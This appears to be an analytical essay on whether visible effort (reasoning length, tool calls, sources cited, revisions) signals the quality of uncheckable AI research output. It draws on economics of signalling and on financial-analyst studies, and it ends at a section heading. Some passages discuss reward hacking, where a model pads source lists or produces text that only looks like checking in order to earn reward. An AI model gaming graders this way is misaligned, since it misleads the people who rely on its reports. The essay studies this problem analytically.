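# Visible effort as a guide to the quality of AI work that cannot be checked

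## What effort proxies are and what they would have to predict

An effort proxy is a visible sign of work, such as the length of an answer or the number of sources behind it, that someone uses to estimate how good the work is. People fall back on these proxies when they cannot check the work itself. Suppose a pension fund asks eight AI research systems how large Japan's elderly consumer market will be in 2050. The eight reports disagree, and the fund has to rely on one of them. Nobody will know the right answer for more than twenty years, but the fund can see that one system ran ninety searches and cited 140 sources, while another ran six and cited eleven. It has to decide whether that difference is a reason to prefer the first report.

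The market question comes from *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which collected reports from nine systems on 40 research tasks. One report on the Japanese market gave long-term estimates and tested how far they depended on its assumptions. Another divided older people into consumer segments and looked for business opportunities. Both addressed the task, so a reader could not choose between them by rejecting one as irrelevant.

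The fund's task is uncheckable, meaning that nobody can verify the output with an acceptable amount of work when it must be judged. This definition is broader than the usual one in AI research. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) counts a task as verifiable if someone can measure correctness against a definitive ground truth, as with a maths answer or working code, and as non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. Similarly, in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a task is unverifiable if the request alone does not settle which outputs are acceptable, because that varies with the evaluator. The size of a market in 2050 is not subjective in either sense, but a forecast of it is uncheckable because the fund has to decide now. A long legal review may likewise contain a definite number of mistakes and still be uncheckable, if finding them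 would take as much work as redoing the review.

### The four main proxies and who can see them

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before answering, many current models write a reasoning trace, in which they try approaches and check intermediate results. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in that trace. Longer reasoning is one way to use more test-time compute, the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. To search the web or run code, it makes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, and continues when the result arrives. The fund's eight research systems are agents.

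Four proxies come up often: reasoning length, tool calls, sources consulted and revisions. They differ a good deal in what an outsider can observe.

Users mostly cannot see a model's reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers receive either a summary of the reasoning trace written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. Anthropic never returns the raw trace but charges for all of it, so the billed token count does not match the visible text. OpenAI also withholds the trace and offers an optional summary, but it reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. A developer may therefore know that a model wrote 30,000 tokens of reasoning but be unable to read any of them. Someone who receives only the finished report may not even know how many tokens there were.

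Tool calls are easier to count, since the developer's own program often runs the tool and returns the result. The agent's log then lists each step with the response it got. But similar counts can cover very different work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyses 9,374 logs of AI agents trying to fix software bugs, and describes two agents that took 37 and 36 steps on the same one-line fix. The first read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, ran several checks and succeeded. The second edited repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

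A reader can count the sources a report cites or, using the log, the sources the system opened. Neither count shows what the search missed. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a report's citations can all be accurate even when the evidence behind them is an unrepresentative sample.

Revisions appear in an agent's log as repeated edits to the same file or draft. They also appear in reasoning traces when a model goes back over earlier steps, but there someone has to decide what counts as a revision. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had a second language model label each chunk of a trace as progress or review, and it agreed with human labels 90% of the time. They measured revision as the share of text spent on review, which is possible only when the trace is readable.

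Grading and training determine whether a model is rewarded for appearing to work hard. An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's work. Wu and colleagues' judge matched human readers' overall preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, but matched their view of which report had the better evidence on only 47. Even when a judge and readers agree about a report on Japan, both may have the facts wrong.

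Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model's behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, called the reward. When there is no ground truth to score against, the reward has to come from human feedback, an AI judge or a model trained on people's preferences. If those graders give higher scores for visible effort, a model can earn reward by displaying it. That would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted to encourage. An effort proxy stops being useful once the signs of effort are easy to imitate.

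### Four questions that studies often mix

"Does more work give better results?" can mean at least four things:

- Do systems that work more do better than systems that work less?
- Do systems do better on the tasks that attract more of their work?
- Of several outputs for one task, is the more laboured one better?
- Does making a system work more improve its output?

The pension fund wants to rank several outputs for one task, so it needs a within-task comparison. A study of any of the other questions can mislead it.

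*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) compares research systems by their average results on 100 queries each. Reports from OpenAI's and Qwen's systems averaged roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, and Gemini's averaged more than 9,000. An AI judge rated Qwen's highest for comprehensiveness and insight. The systems also differ in their models and training, so figures like these cannot isolate the contribution of length. Even a clean relation between length and quality would mainly help the fund choose a supplier, and the suppliers' past scores would be a more direct guide to that choice.

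Differences in difficulty complicate comparisons of effort between tasks. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers 1,000 agent runs on 200 tasks from four datasets. Harder tasks generally took more steps, and failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets. (In the fourth, a rule ended the run as soon as the model did anything other than call a tool.) This is not good evidence that the extra steps caused the failures. OpenAI describes its models as using fewer tokens on simple tasks and thinking harder on complex ones, so the amount of work partly reflects how hard the task was. That doesn't help the fund compare its eight reports, which all answer the same question.

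A proper within-task comparison takes several attempts at each task and a record of which ones succeeded. Feng and colleagues collected 16 reasoning traces per question from each of ten models. They subtracted the question's average length from the length of each trace, did the same with correctness, and correlated what was left. Questions on which a model got all 16 right or all 16 wrong dropped out, since they cannot show whether longer attempts do better. For most of the models, the shorter traces were more often correct. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, drew 128 responses per problem from two models and found the same. Looking at individual cases, they saw that long responses typically followed an early critical mistake, such as setting off down the wrong solution path. (Repeated attempts also yield a signal that has nothing to do with effort: agreement between samples, or self-consistency,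 which is how often independent attempts reach the same answer.)

Wang and colleagues' account of the long responses also explains why it is a separate question whether making a system work more improves its answers. A model might do better on average when its developer allows it more reasoning, and its longest attempts at a given problem might still be its worst, because those are the attempts that ran into trouble. OpenAI offers effort settings that range, depending on the model, from "none" to "max". It associates higher settings with higher quality, but advises developers to use the second-highest only when their own tests show a clear benefit.

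The two relations can also differ in the other direction. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares Qwen3 models on the same instructions with reasoning switched on and off. For one class of instructions, which the paper calls Precision, switching reasoning on lowered the pass rate by 8.5 percentage points. Yet among the runs with reasoning on, longer traces went with slightly more success on that class (a correlation of about 0.18). Someone who had only this correlation would have wrongly expected switching reasoning on to help. The correlation pools different prompts, so it is not a within-task result either.

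### How pooling tasks reverses the answer

Pooled figures can mislead badly. In an invented example, a system answers an easy task and a hard task 100 times each. Most of its answers are short on the easy task and long on the hard one.

| | Short answers | Correct | Long answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90 | 90% | 10 | 95% |
| Hard task | 10 | 30% | 90 | 40% |
| Both tasks pooled | 100 | 84% | 100 | 45.5% |

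Long answers score higher than short ones on both tasks, 95% to 90% on the easy task and 40% to 30% on the hard one. But short answers score higher when the two tasks are pooled, because 90% of them are on the easy task, while 90% of long answers are on the hard one. The pooled score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% for short answers and 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.5% for long answers, a difference of 38.5 points.

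The 38.5-point gap combines a gain and a larger loss for long answers. They gain 9.5 points because they are better within each task, by 5 points on the easy task (a tenth of long answers) and 10 points on the hard one (nine tenths). They lose 48 points because 90% of them are attempts at the hard task, compared with 10% of short answers, and short answers score 60 points lower on that task than on the easy one (0.8 × 60 = 48). When every candidate answers the same task, the 48-point loss disappears, so a fund that trusted the pooled figure would pick the short report and be worse off.

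Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found a real case of it. Their 19 agents all attempted the same 500 bug-fixing tasks, apart from a few missing runs. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. They then took the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, and compared runs on the same task. In this comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6, and were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

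I would not read this as showing that extra steps mark the better output, because each agent ran only once per task.

The comparison is between different agents, and the more capable ones may simply take more steps. The fund's eight reports also come from different systems, so a step count might help the fund, but only as a rough guide to which system is stronger. Comparing repeated attempts by a single system rules out differences between systems as an explanation.

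Pooling answers to different questions can also exaggerate a relation without reversing it. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two small models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. The pattern was much weaker among answers to the same question. Accuracy usually rose a little with length before it fell, peaking somewhere from the shortest to the fourth shortest of the ten answers.

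In other data the relation disappears. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examines whether models depend more on their written reasoning when they are less confident of the answer. The correlation between confidence and dependence was −0.97 across languages, but −0.01 within each language.

### Evidence from tasks with known outcomes

Nearly all the evidence on effort proxies comes from tasks whose results someone could eventually check, such as maths problems with answer keys, bugs with test suites, or forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Researchers use these tasks because they can't test whether visible effort predicts quality without knowing which outputs were better.

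Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced this requirement in *UQ*, where they assembled 500 unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange websites and built AI validators to screen candidate answers. They could not measure the validators' accuracy on the unsolved questions, so they measured it on an exam with known answers. For the unsolved questions, human experts checked 91 of the 144 answers that had passed the screening and accepted 10. An effort proxy for uncheckable tasks also has to be tested on checkable ones, and how well the results carry over is a further uncertainty.

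## When visible effort signals quality in theory, and when it stops

Evidence from checkable tasks that effort signals quality carries over to uncheckable ones only if the cause of the link is present in both. One possibility is that work improves the output. A research system that opens forty sources may find a figure that a system with six never sees. The other is that able workers get the same work done faster. A strong analyst gets through forty sources in the time a weak one needs for ten, so a long source list suggests a strong analyst even if the last thirty sources changed nothing in the report.

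Once people start to rank by effort, it matters why effort and quality are linked. If effort improves output, a worker who adds effort to impress the reader also makes the report better. If they are linked only because abler workers put in more effort, the added effort improves nothing, and the link lasts only while weak workers find that effort too hard to copy.

### Why the signal has to cost weak workers more

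Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied employers who must hire people before they know how productive those people are. He called characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age, "indices", and those they can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education, "signals". By that definition, every effort proxy is a signal.

In his main example, Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* in money, time and strain, but a Group II worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so workers get either exactly *y*\* or none.

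- A Group I worker buys nothing if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means *y*\* > 1.
- A Group II worker buys *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At 1.5, a Group I worker would keep only 0.5 after paying for education, so they choose the uneducated wage of 1. A Group II worker would keep 1.25, so they choose education. The new hires' performance then confirms the employer's beliefs, and the employer keeps using the threshold. Raising the threshold within this range would make Group II workers spend more on education without improving the sorting.

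Education works as a signal here only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If both groups pay *y*, any wage offer that persuades one group to buy education also persuades the other, and Spence concluded that education "could never be an effective signal" in such a market. Workers may still buy it. Suppose half of them belong to Group I, and the employer pays the average of 1.5 to people with education and 1 to people without. Everyone buys education if it costs less than 0.5, so the employer learns nothing from it.

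A difference in cost is necessary for a signal to work, but it is not sufficient. If education came only in lumps of one or three units, one unit would cost too little to deter Group I and three would cost too much for Group II. Spence also pointed out that when education raises productivity a lot relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily and it may stop working as a signal. The same could happen with test-time compute if more reasoning is clearly worth its cost, because every supplier would then use more of it and the amount would no longer distinguish them.

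Spence's employer, unlike the pension fund, eventually sees how productive a worker is, so experience corrects a mistaken belief about education. A financial analyst's extra forecasts, which may be a signal in Spence's sense, can also soon be checked against what happened. The fund could believe for twenty years that long source lists indicate good market estimates and never see evidence against it.

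### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

In Spence's example the signal leaves the work itself unchanged. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens to the work when pay depends on only part of it. If a factory can easily count output but has trouble judging its quality, paying by the piece may lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

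Their formal result concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The contractor divides time between things the homeowner can't measure, such as attention to detail, and things the homeowner can, such as finishing on schedule. Four assumptions do the work:

- The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor spends no time on the unmeasured part.
- An hour costs the contractor the same wherever it goes.
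- The contractor is willing to put in a certain number of hours without a bonus.
- Some division of those hours between the two parts gives the homeowner something of value.

Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't care how to divide the hours and will follow the homeowner's instructions. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns more than an hour spent on detail and is no harder. The contractor then spends every hour on punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. Among contracts that pay a base sum plus a constant rate for measured performance, the fixed wage is therefore the best, even when the contractor is not averse to risk.

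The conclusion is this strong because the two activities compete for every hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider activities that make each other easier, which strengthens the case for rewarding the measurable one. Either case could apply to research reports. Opening more sources might make it easier to weigh the evidence, but an agent with a limited number of steps may also spend them on more searches, because searches earn reward, and never read closely what it has found. Factories that pay piece rates can guard against this kind of neglect by also inspecting quality, but buyers of uncheckable work can't.

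### How higher stakes muddle a signal

Spence's perfect sorting requires that workers differ in only one way that matters. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in two ways. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and their gaming ability is how easily they can go beyond it. As the stakes rise, observed actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

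The same two economists give a simple version in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019):

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *x* is the action that the judge observes, *η* is the natural action and *γ* is gaming ability. *β* is the weight that the judge's decision puts on *x*, and *m* measures how easy *x* is to manipulate in general. In one application, the judge is a search engine, *η* is a website's real relevance and *γ* is its owner's skill at search engine optimisation. For a research report, *η* could be the number of sources a system would cite if nobody counted them, and *γ* the supplier's readiness to pad the list.

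Suppose *η* and *γ* are uncorrelated and vary equally, and *m* is 1. The correlation between what the judge sees and the natural action is then 1/√(1 + *β*²). It is 1 when the judge ignores *x*, and 0.71 when *β* is 1, the weight that would be right if nobody gamed the measure. This is a gradual version of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once someone uses them for control, and people often rephrase this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the linear model, the measure gets gradually worse, rather than collapsing, as the judge relies on it more heavily and people game it more.

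That suggests relying less on the measure. In this example, a judge who keeps re-estimating the best weight as behaviour changes settles at a *β* of about 0.68, but would make more accurate decisions by committing to about 0.59. There is less gaming at that weight, and the resulting data would justify raising it to 0.74, so the judge has to keep resisting the temptation to do so.

This restraint benefits only a judge whose rule changes other people's behaviour. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank among many that underuses credit scores just puts itself at a disadvantage. The fund is in the same position, since suppliers won't redesign their systems to suit one customer. But a developer who decides what to reward in training can commit to the restraint. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing an action to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones, so other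 buyers' habits may hurt the fund too.

The best test of muddled information among these works went against the simple prediction. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied a Brazilian exam that the government had used to measure high school quality. The country's selective federal universities began adopting it for admissions in 2009, some of them years before others, so similar students took the same exam with low stakes in some places and high stakes in others.

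Higher stakes widened the score gap between private and public school students by roughly 10%, which is consistent with richer students paying for preparation. Yet the correlations between scores and both staying in college and graduating rose by roughly 10–30%, and prediction also improved among students on the same college programmes. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students were too early in their careers. Private school students had improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve more on those that best predicted college results.

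So gaming ability can include something the judge wants. These students raised their scores partly by learning material that later proved useful. The same may be true of an effort proxy, depending on what a system has to do to produce it. Working through a calculation a second time may catch an error, but adding thirty unread sources to a bibliography won't.

### Why a struggling worker also works longer

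Extra effort can be a sign of worse work, because people work longer when they are struggling. The models so far don't capture this, since in them extra effort is at worst uninformative. Differences in difficulty between tasks easily produce this pattern. Less obviously, it can also appear among repeated attempts at one task, which is the comparison that ranking needs.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, model someone choosing between two options. Noisy evidence arrives over time, and its running total drifts towards the better option. If an experimenter sets the stopping time, later decisions are more accurate. With the drift and the noise both set to 1, decisions are 84% accurate after one unit of time and 98% accurate after four.

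The relation changes when the decision maker chooses when to stop. If they stop once the running total reaches a threshold *b* in favour of either option, the odds of being right are e^(2*b*) to 1, with the same drift and noise. If the threshold never moves, fast and slow decisions are equally accurate. But a person who doesn't know how much better one option is should lower the threshold as time passes. If a lot of evidence has left the total near zero, the options are probably close, and there is little to gain from looking further. Someone who stops while the threshold is at 1 is right 88% of the time, compared with 73% once it has fallen to 0.5.

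Both percentages are for the same choice, with the same real difference between the options. Attempts are slow when the early evidence happens to be confusing, and they resemble the long responses that Wang and colleagues traced to early mistakes. In this model's terms, an effort setting imposes extra time from outside, as the experimenter does, while an effort proxy records how much time the worker chose to take.

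*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to people who also choose what to learn about. Later decisions rest on more information, but easy decisions end early, and in this model earlier decisions are at least as likely to be correct as later ones.

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied real decisions in professional chess, analysing more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 games between players of about grandmaster strength. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which players often memorise, and used a chess engine much stronger than any human to judge the rest. Players took longer when the position was complex or the best move was harder to identify. Faster moves were better, even after the analysis allowed for complexity, uncertainty and time pressure.

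Much of this may still come from difficulty that the measures missed. Players rarely face the same position twice, so the study compares different decisions by one player rather than several attempts at one decision. Time itself did seem to help. Among moves that took equally long, those made under more time pressure were worse.

Confidence can also reverse the relation between visible effort and quality. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To describe countersignalling, in which the strongest people show less effort than middling ones. It requires that observers have some other, noisy information about ability. Middling people signal because they fear this information won't distinguish them from the weakest. The strongest are confident that it will, so they don't signal. An economist with a long record of good forecasts can send the fund two pages, while a less established one attaches an eighty-page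 appendix.

### What a correlation is worth when ranking

Suppose that the proxy and quality are jointly normal with correlation *r* across *n* reports on one task, and that both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Quality then equals *r* times the proxy plus a remainder that is independent of the proxy. The remainder still averages zero when we choose the report with the highest proxy, so the expected gain in quality is *r* times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws.

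| Number of reports | Expected maximum | Gain if *r* = 0.1 | Gain if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 14 | 1.70 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

With eight reports and a correlation of 0.3 between visible effort and quality, the fund can expect to gain 0.43 standard deviations of quality over a random choice by picking the report with the most visible effort. If it knew the quality of every report, it could expect to gain 1.42. If the correlation is −0.3, the same rule loses 0.43 on average, and the fund would do better to pick the report with the least visible effort.

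The sign of the correlation therefore matters a great deal, and the fund may not know it. Because the gain is proportional to *r*, the expected gain depends on the average of the values the fund thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. If the fund gives a 70% chance to a correlation of 0.3 and a 30% chance to −0.3, the average is 0.12 and the expected gain shrinks to 0.17 standard deviations. If the two are equally likely, the expected gain is zero. Gaming also reduces the gain. If padding is unrelated to quality and heavy enough to multiply the correlation by 0.71, as in the linear model with *β* at 1, a correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.21 and the gain falls from 0.43 to 0.30.

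A more intuitive figure is the chance that, of two reports, the one that scores higher on the proxy is better. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) credit Dunlap with extending this kind of probability to correlations in 1994. For jointly normal variables with correlation *r*, it is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, or about 53% at a correlation of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 67% at 0.5. At 0.3, someone choosing between two reports by visible effort would pick the worse one about 40% of the time.

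These formulas use the within-task correlation for *r*, not the pooled one. They also assume a straight-line relation. If quality rises and then falls with length, as Su and colleagues found, the longest of eight answers could be among the worst, even if moderate length is a good sign.

### When weak outputs copy the sign

In an invented example of the effect of imitation, half of 100 outputs are good, and 80% of the good ones and 30% of the weak ones cite many sources. That is 40 good outputs and 15 weak ones, so an output that cites many sources has a 40/55, or 73%, probability of being good. Some of the other 35 weak outputs then start to cite many sources too, while the good ones don't change.

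| Share of the other weak outputs that copy | Chance of being good, with the sign | Chance of being good, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% |
| Half | 55% | 36% |
| All | 44% | 100% |

If half of the weak outputs that lacked the sign gain it through copying, the sign is worth little. If five sevenths of them do, it is worthless, because 80% of weak outputs then show it, the same share as for good ones. Beyond that point, an output with many sources is less likely to be good than one picked at random. If all of them gain the sign, every weak output has it, while a fifth of the good ones still lack it.

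A reader who knew that every weak output had copied the sign could choose one of the ten outputs without it and be certain it was good. But if the producers of those ten then added sources too, every output would show the sign, and the chance of quality would return to 50%, as when all of Spence's workers buy education. A reader who doesn't know about the copying will keep relying on the 73% figure, and will have no results to correct it with if the task can't be checked.

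### Which assumptions hold for a language model

Spence's condition mostly fails. A token costs the same to produce in a correct derivation as in a mistaken one, and a search costs the same whether or not the system makes good use of the result. Both also cost little compared with the value of the decision. A fund about to invest based on a market estimate will hardly notice the added cost of running ninety searches instead of six. When a supplier bills by the token, the customer pays for the extra reasoning, so the supplier may even profit from it.

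A tight token budget could again make visible effort slightly harder for a weak model to produce than for a strong one. If a system may use 10,000 tokens and a strong model solves the problem in 4,000, it has 6,000 left for checks, while a weak model may run out before it finishes. But the weak model can also stop working on the problem early and use the remaining tokens for text that looks like checking, so a budget helps only if such text is hard to produce without doing the work.

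Effort may still signal quality because work improves the output, whether or not the effort is costly. This can hold for a model as well as for a person, but experiments have to show how far it does. Proxies can also stay informative where nobody rewards them. A model whose training never favoured long source lists will produce something like Frankel and Kartik's natural action, although a long list may then mean that the search was going badly.

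Their model also implies that gaming muddles a comparison only when the candidates differ in their ability to game, so it matters who produced the outputs. If one system writes all eight reports and pads each by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. If eight suppliers with different training write them, the padding may vary widely, and a ranking by number of sources would then partly reflect their training. Using a single system no longer protects the ranking if the amount of padding depends on the report. For example, a training reward for reaching twenty sources would lead the system to add fifteen to a report that had five and none to a report that had twenty, making the two look alike.

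Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example applies fairly well to training. A model under reinforcement learning has no preferences about hours, but training strengthens whatever earns reward, and a limit on steps or tokens means that doing more of one activity leaves less room for others. A reward that doesn't depend on visible effort would be the equivalent of a fixed wage. Developers can easily leave source counts and length out of a formula. When a human rater or an AI judge provides the reward, they also have to make sure that the grader doesn't give higher scores for length or more sources.

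## Records of financial analysts and forecasters

Financial analysts provide the best human evidence on effort proxies, because outsiders can see some of their effort in advance and learn later who was right. Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and forecast companies' earnings per share, and investors use these forecasts when deciding what to buy. On average, sixteen or seventeen analysts cover the same American company, so an investor faces much the same problem as the pension fund, with many answers to one question. Databases record how often each analyst made a forecast and what else they predicted. Investors can check the forecasts some months later, when the company publishes its accounts.

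Forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers assign probabilities to political events, offer the same combination. In both settings the competing answers come from different people, as the fund's eight reports come from different suppliers. A link between effort and accuracy may therefore only mean that better forecasters do more work.

### How often analysts revise their forecasts

Researchers can rarely watch analysts work, so they have usually measured effort by counting forecasts. Someone who issues eight earnings forecasts for a company in a year has presumably paid it more attention than someone who issues two. This measure goes back to *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts* (Jacob, Lys and Neale, 1999). Jacob and colleagues also tested whether analysts learn by doing. Analysts with more experience of a company were more accurate, but the link disappeared once the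 researchers controlled for how good each analyst was at forecasting that company. Experience may have looked useful because analysts who were good at forecasting a company kept covering it.

In a study from the same year, Michael Clement found that analysts' accuracy rose with their experience and the size of their employer, and fell with the number of companies and industries they followed. The last result is at least consistent with effort mattering, because an analyst who follows thirty companies has less time for each than one who follows ten.

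An obvious objection to counting forecasts is that people who revise often tend to have a recent forecast on record, which draws on newer information, including what other analysts have just published. *Analyst Characteristics, Timing of Forecast Revisions, and Analyst Forecasting Ability* (Kim, Lobo and Song, 2011) addresses this by comparing each revised forecast with the consensus at that moment. If the consensus misses by ten cents a share and the revised forecast misses by seven, the analyst has improved on the consensus by three cents. Across 242,701 quarterly revisions from 1990 to 2009, experienced analysts and those at large brokerages tended to revise later in the quarter, which gave them a timing advantage, but they also improved more on the consensus. Their skill therefore isn't just a result of timing, though the study tested analysts' characteristics and not how often they revised.

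*Analyst ability and research effort* (Pope and Wang, 2023) provides a more direct check on frequency. It analyses 390,204 earnings forecasts, holding the age of the forecast constant, and compares the analysts with the highest and lowest values of each measure among those covering the same company in the same year. The figures are reductions in error, as a percentage of the average error for that company and year.

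| Comparison | Between analysts | Same analyst and company over time |
|---|---|---|
| Newest forecast against oldest | 55.0 | 50.7 |
| Most earnings forecasts against fewest | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Most timely analyst against least | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Most types of forecast against fewest | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Analysts who forecast more often were more accurate even when the forecasts compared were the same age, so the objection doesn't explain the whole relation. But a forecast's age mattered more than four times as much as how often the analyst made one, so an investor who could see only one of the two would learn more from the forecast's date.

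Revising often also has a drawback for analysts because, as Kim and colleagues note, it can suggest to the market that their earlier information was poor. Analysts therefore have some reason to hold back revisions that add nothing, which helps keep the number of revisions informative.

Klettke, Homburg and Gell (2015), in *How to Measure Analyst Forecast Effort*, argue that counting an analyst's forecasts for one company misses much of the analyst's work. They measured effort across all the companies each analyst covered, reasoning that someone who generally works hard probably works hard on any given company, even if they issue few forecasts for it. Their measure explained differences in accuracy better than the usual count, and analysts who scored high on it had better career prospects. Because it describes the analyst rather than any one forecast, a similar measure could help the fund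 choose a supplier but not judge a particular piece of work.

### How many things an analyst forecasts

Besides earnings forecasts, analysts can publish forecasts of sales, cash flow, dividends, capital expenditure and other items in a company's accounts. Pope and Wang identified 23 such types in data from 2001 to 2020. They counted an item once for each future year that an analyst forecast it. By this count, the average analyst supplied 7.6 of these forecasts per company in 2002 and 25.9 in 2019. To adjust for this growth and for differences between companies, Pope and Wang gave the analyst with the lowest count for a company in a given year a score of 0 and the analyst with the highest a score of 1.

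Earnings forecasts from the analyst with the most types were 4.90% more accurate than those from the analyst with the fewest. Price targets, which predict the share price a year ahead, were 1.90% more accurate. These differences allow for how often the analyst forecast, their experience, their employer's size and several other characteristics. If the average analyst missed a company's earnings by ten cents a share, the 4.90% would amount to about half a cent.

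Some of the variation in the number of types has little to do with effort on a given company. A fifth of the variation is linked to the analyst's employer, perhaps because brokerages hand out template models with the same lines to fill in. To control for such differences, Pope and Wang used firm-analyst fixed effects, which compare an analyst with their own record on the same company in other years. Analysts' earnings forecasts and price targets were still better in years when they supplied relatively more types. The difference between the two extremes was 2.41% for earnings forecasts and 2.32% for price targets. Lasting differences in talent can't produce that result, so something about the analyst's work on that company in that year has to differ.

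Longer lists of forecasts may, however, reflect an analyst's confidence rather than effort. An item enters the database only if the analyst both forecasts it and chooses to report it, so Pope and Wang cannot tell whether a missing item was never forecast or was withheld. An analyst may forecast twenty items for every company but publish all twenty only when confident in them. Investors can use list length to rank forecasts under either explanation. But if confidence is the explanation and investors began to reward long lists, analysts could lengthen theirs without extra work by publishing forecasts they had always prepared but never trusted.

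Pope and Wang argue that this doesn't ruin the signal because every published line is something the analyst can get wrong in public. Within a year or so the company reports its actual sales and capital expenditure, and anyone can compare them with the forecasts. A careless analyst who fills in fifteen lines risks fifteen visible errors. Sending the signal is therefore riskier for weak analysts, as Spence's theory requires, but most of the harm comes afterwards. Pope and Wang did not measure this harm, so their explanation is plausible but untested. A bibliography carries much less of this risk, because a source that nobody read will not turn out to be wrong a year later.

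Sales forecasts once marked out more serious analysts, but they lost their value as a sign as they became common. By 2020, 92.2% of analysts supplied one for the companies where anyone did, and issuing one no longer helped investors judge earnings accuracy if they already knew how many types of forecast the analyst issued. The number of types was linked with accuracy both before and after 2010. It more than tripled over the period, but the gap between the analysts who issued the most types and those who issued the fewest also widened.

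#### What the difference is worth when choosing one forecast

Going from the fewest types to the most is a large step. A more typical difference of one standard deviation goes with 1.67% less error. Errors vary by about 80% of the average, so the standardised effect is 0.02 (1.67 divided by 80). If that were the correlation, choosing whichever of two forecasts had more types would find the better one 50.7% of the time, and choosing the one with the most types out of eight would gain 0.03 standard deviations. The same rough calculation gives about 0.05 for the number of earnings forecasts. Both figures hold other characteristics constant, so someone who knew nothing else about the analysts might gain somewhat more or less.

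Pope and Wang nevertheless report large gains for investors. One strategy bought the stocks with the biggest upward revisions in expected earnings and bet against those with the biggest downward revisions. Before trading costs, it returned 10.75% a year using only analysts with above-median numbers of types and 0.66% using only those below the median. The strategy took the median of several analysts' forecasts for each company and held about 300 stocks at a time, so luck in individual forecasts largely averaged out. The fund gets no such averaging because it is choosing one report on one question.

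### Hours at work

Ben-Rephael, Carlin and colleagues (2026) measured effort more directly in *All in a Day's Work*. Analysts rely heavily on Bloomberg terminals, which record minute by minute whether a user is active. The researchers used these records to estimate the working days of 336 analysts at 42 brokerages between September 2017 and March 2021. The average day lasted 9.8 hours.

Analysts who worked longer days were slightly more accurate. A working day one standard deviation longer was associated with a forecast error about 2% of a standard deviation smaller, relative to other analysts forecasting the same earnings. The effect for forecast types, a quite different measure of work, was almost exactly the same size.

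Ben-Rephael and colleagues used the COVID lockdown to test whether the extra hours helped. Analysts who had commuted further before the lockdown saved more time when they began working from home. Each hour of previous commuting predicted a working day 1.3 hours longer, and the researchers estimate that the longer days cut relative forecast error by 8.5%. The former commuters may also have been better rested, which could explain some of the gain. Still, this is the best evidence in the analyst studies that additional work improves forecasts, because the change in hours came from the lockdown rather than from the analyst's ability or interest in a company.

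Analysts who spent more days away from Bloomberg at events organised by the companies they covered were more accurate. During the lockdown, the relative errors of those who had previously been away the most rose by 11.7%, mainly for companies at least 300 miles away. Other Bloomberg users see a green dot beside an analyst's name when the analyst is online, and it turns yellow after fifteen minutes without activity. Ranking analysts by their green dots would therefore have counted these company visits against them.

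### Updating in a forecasting tournament

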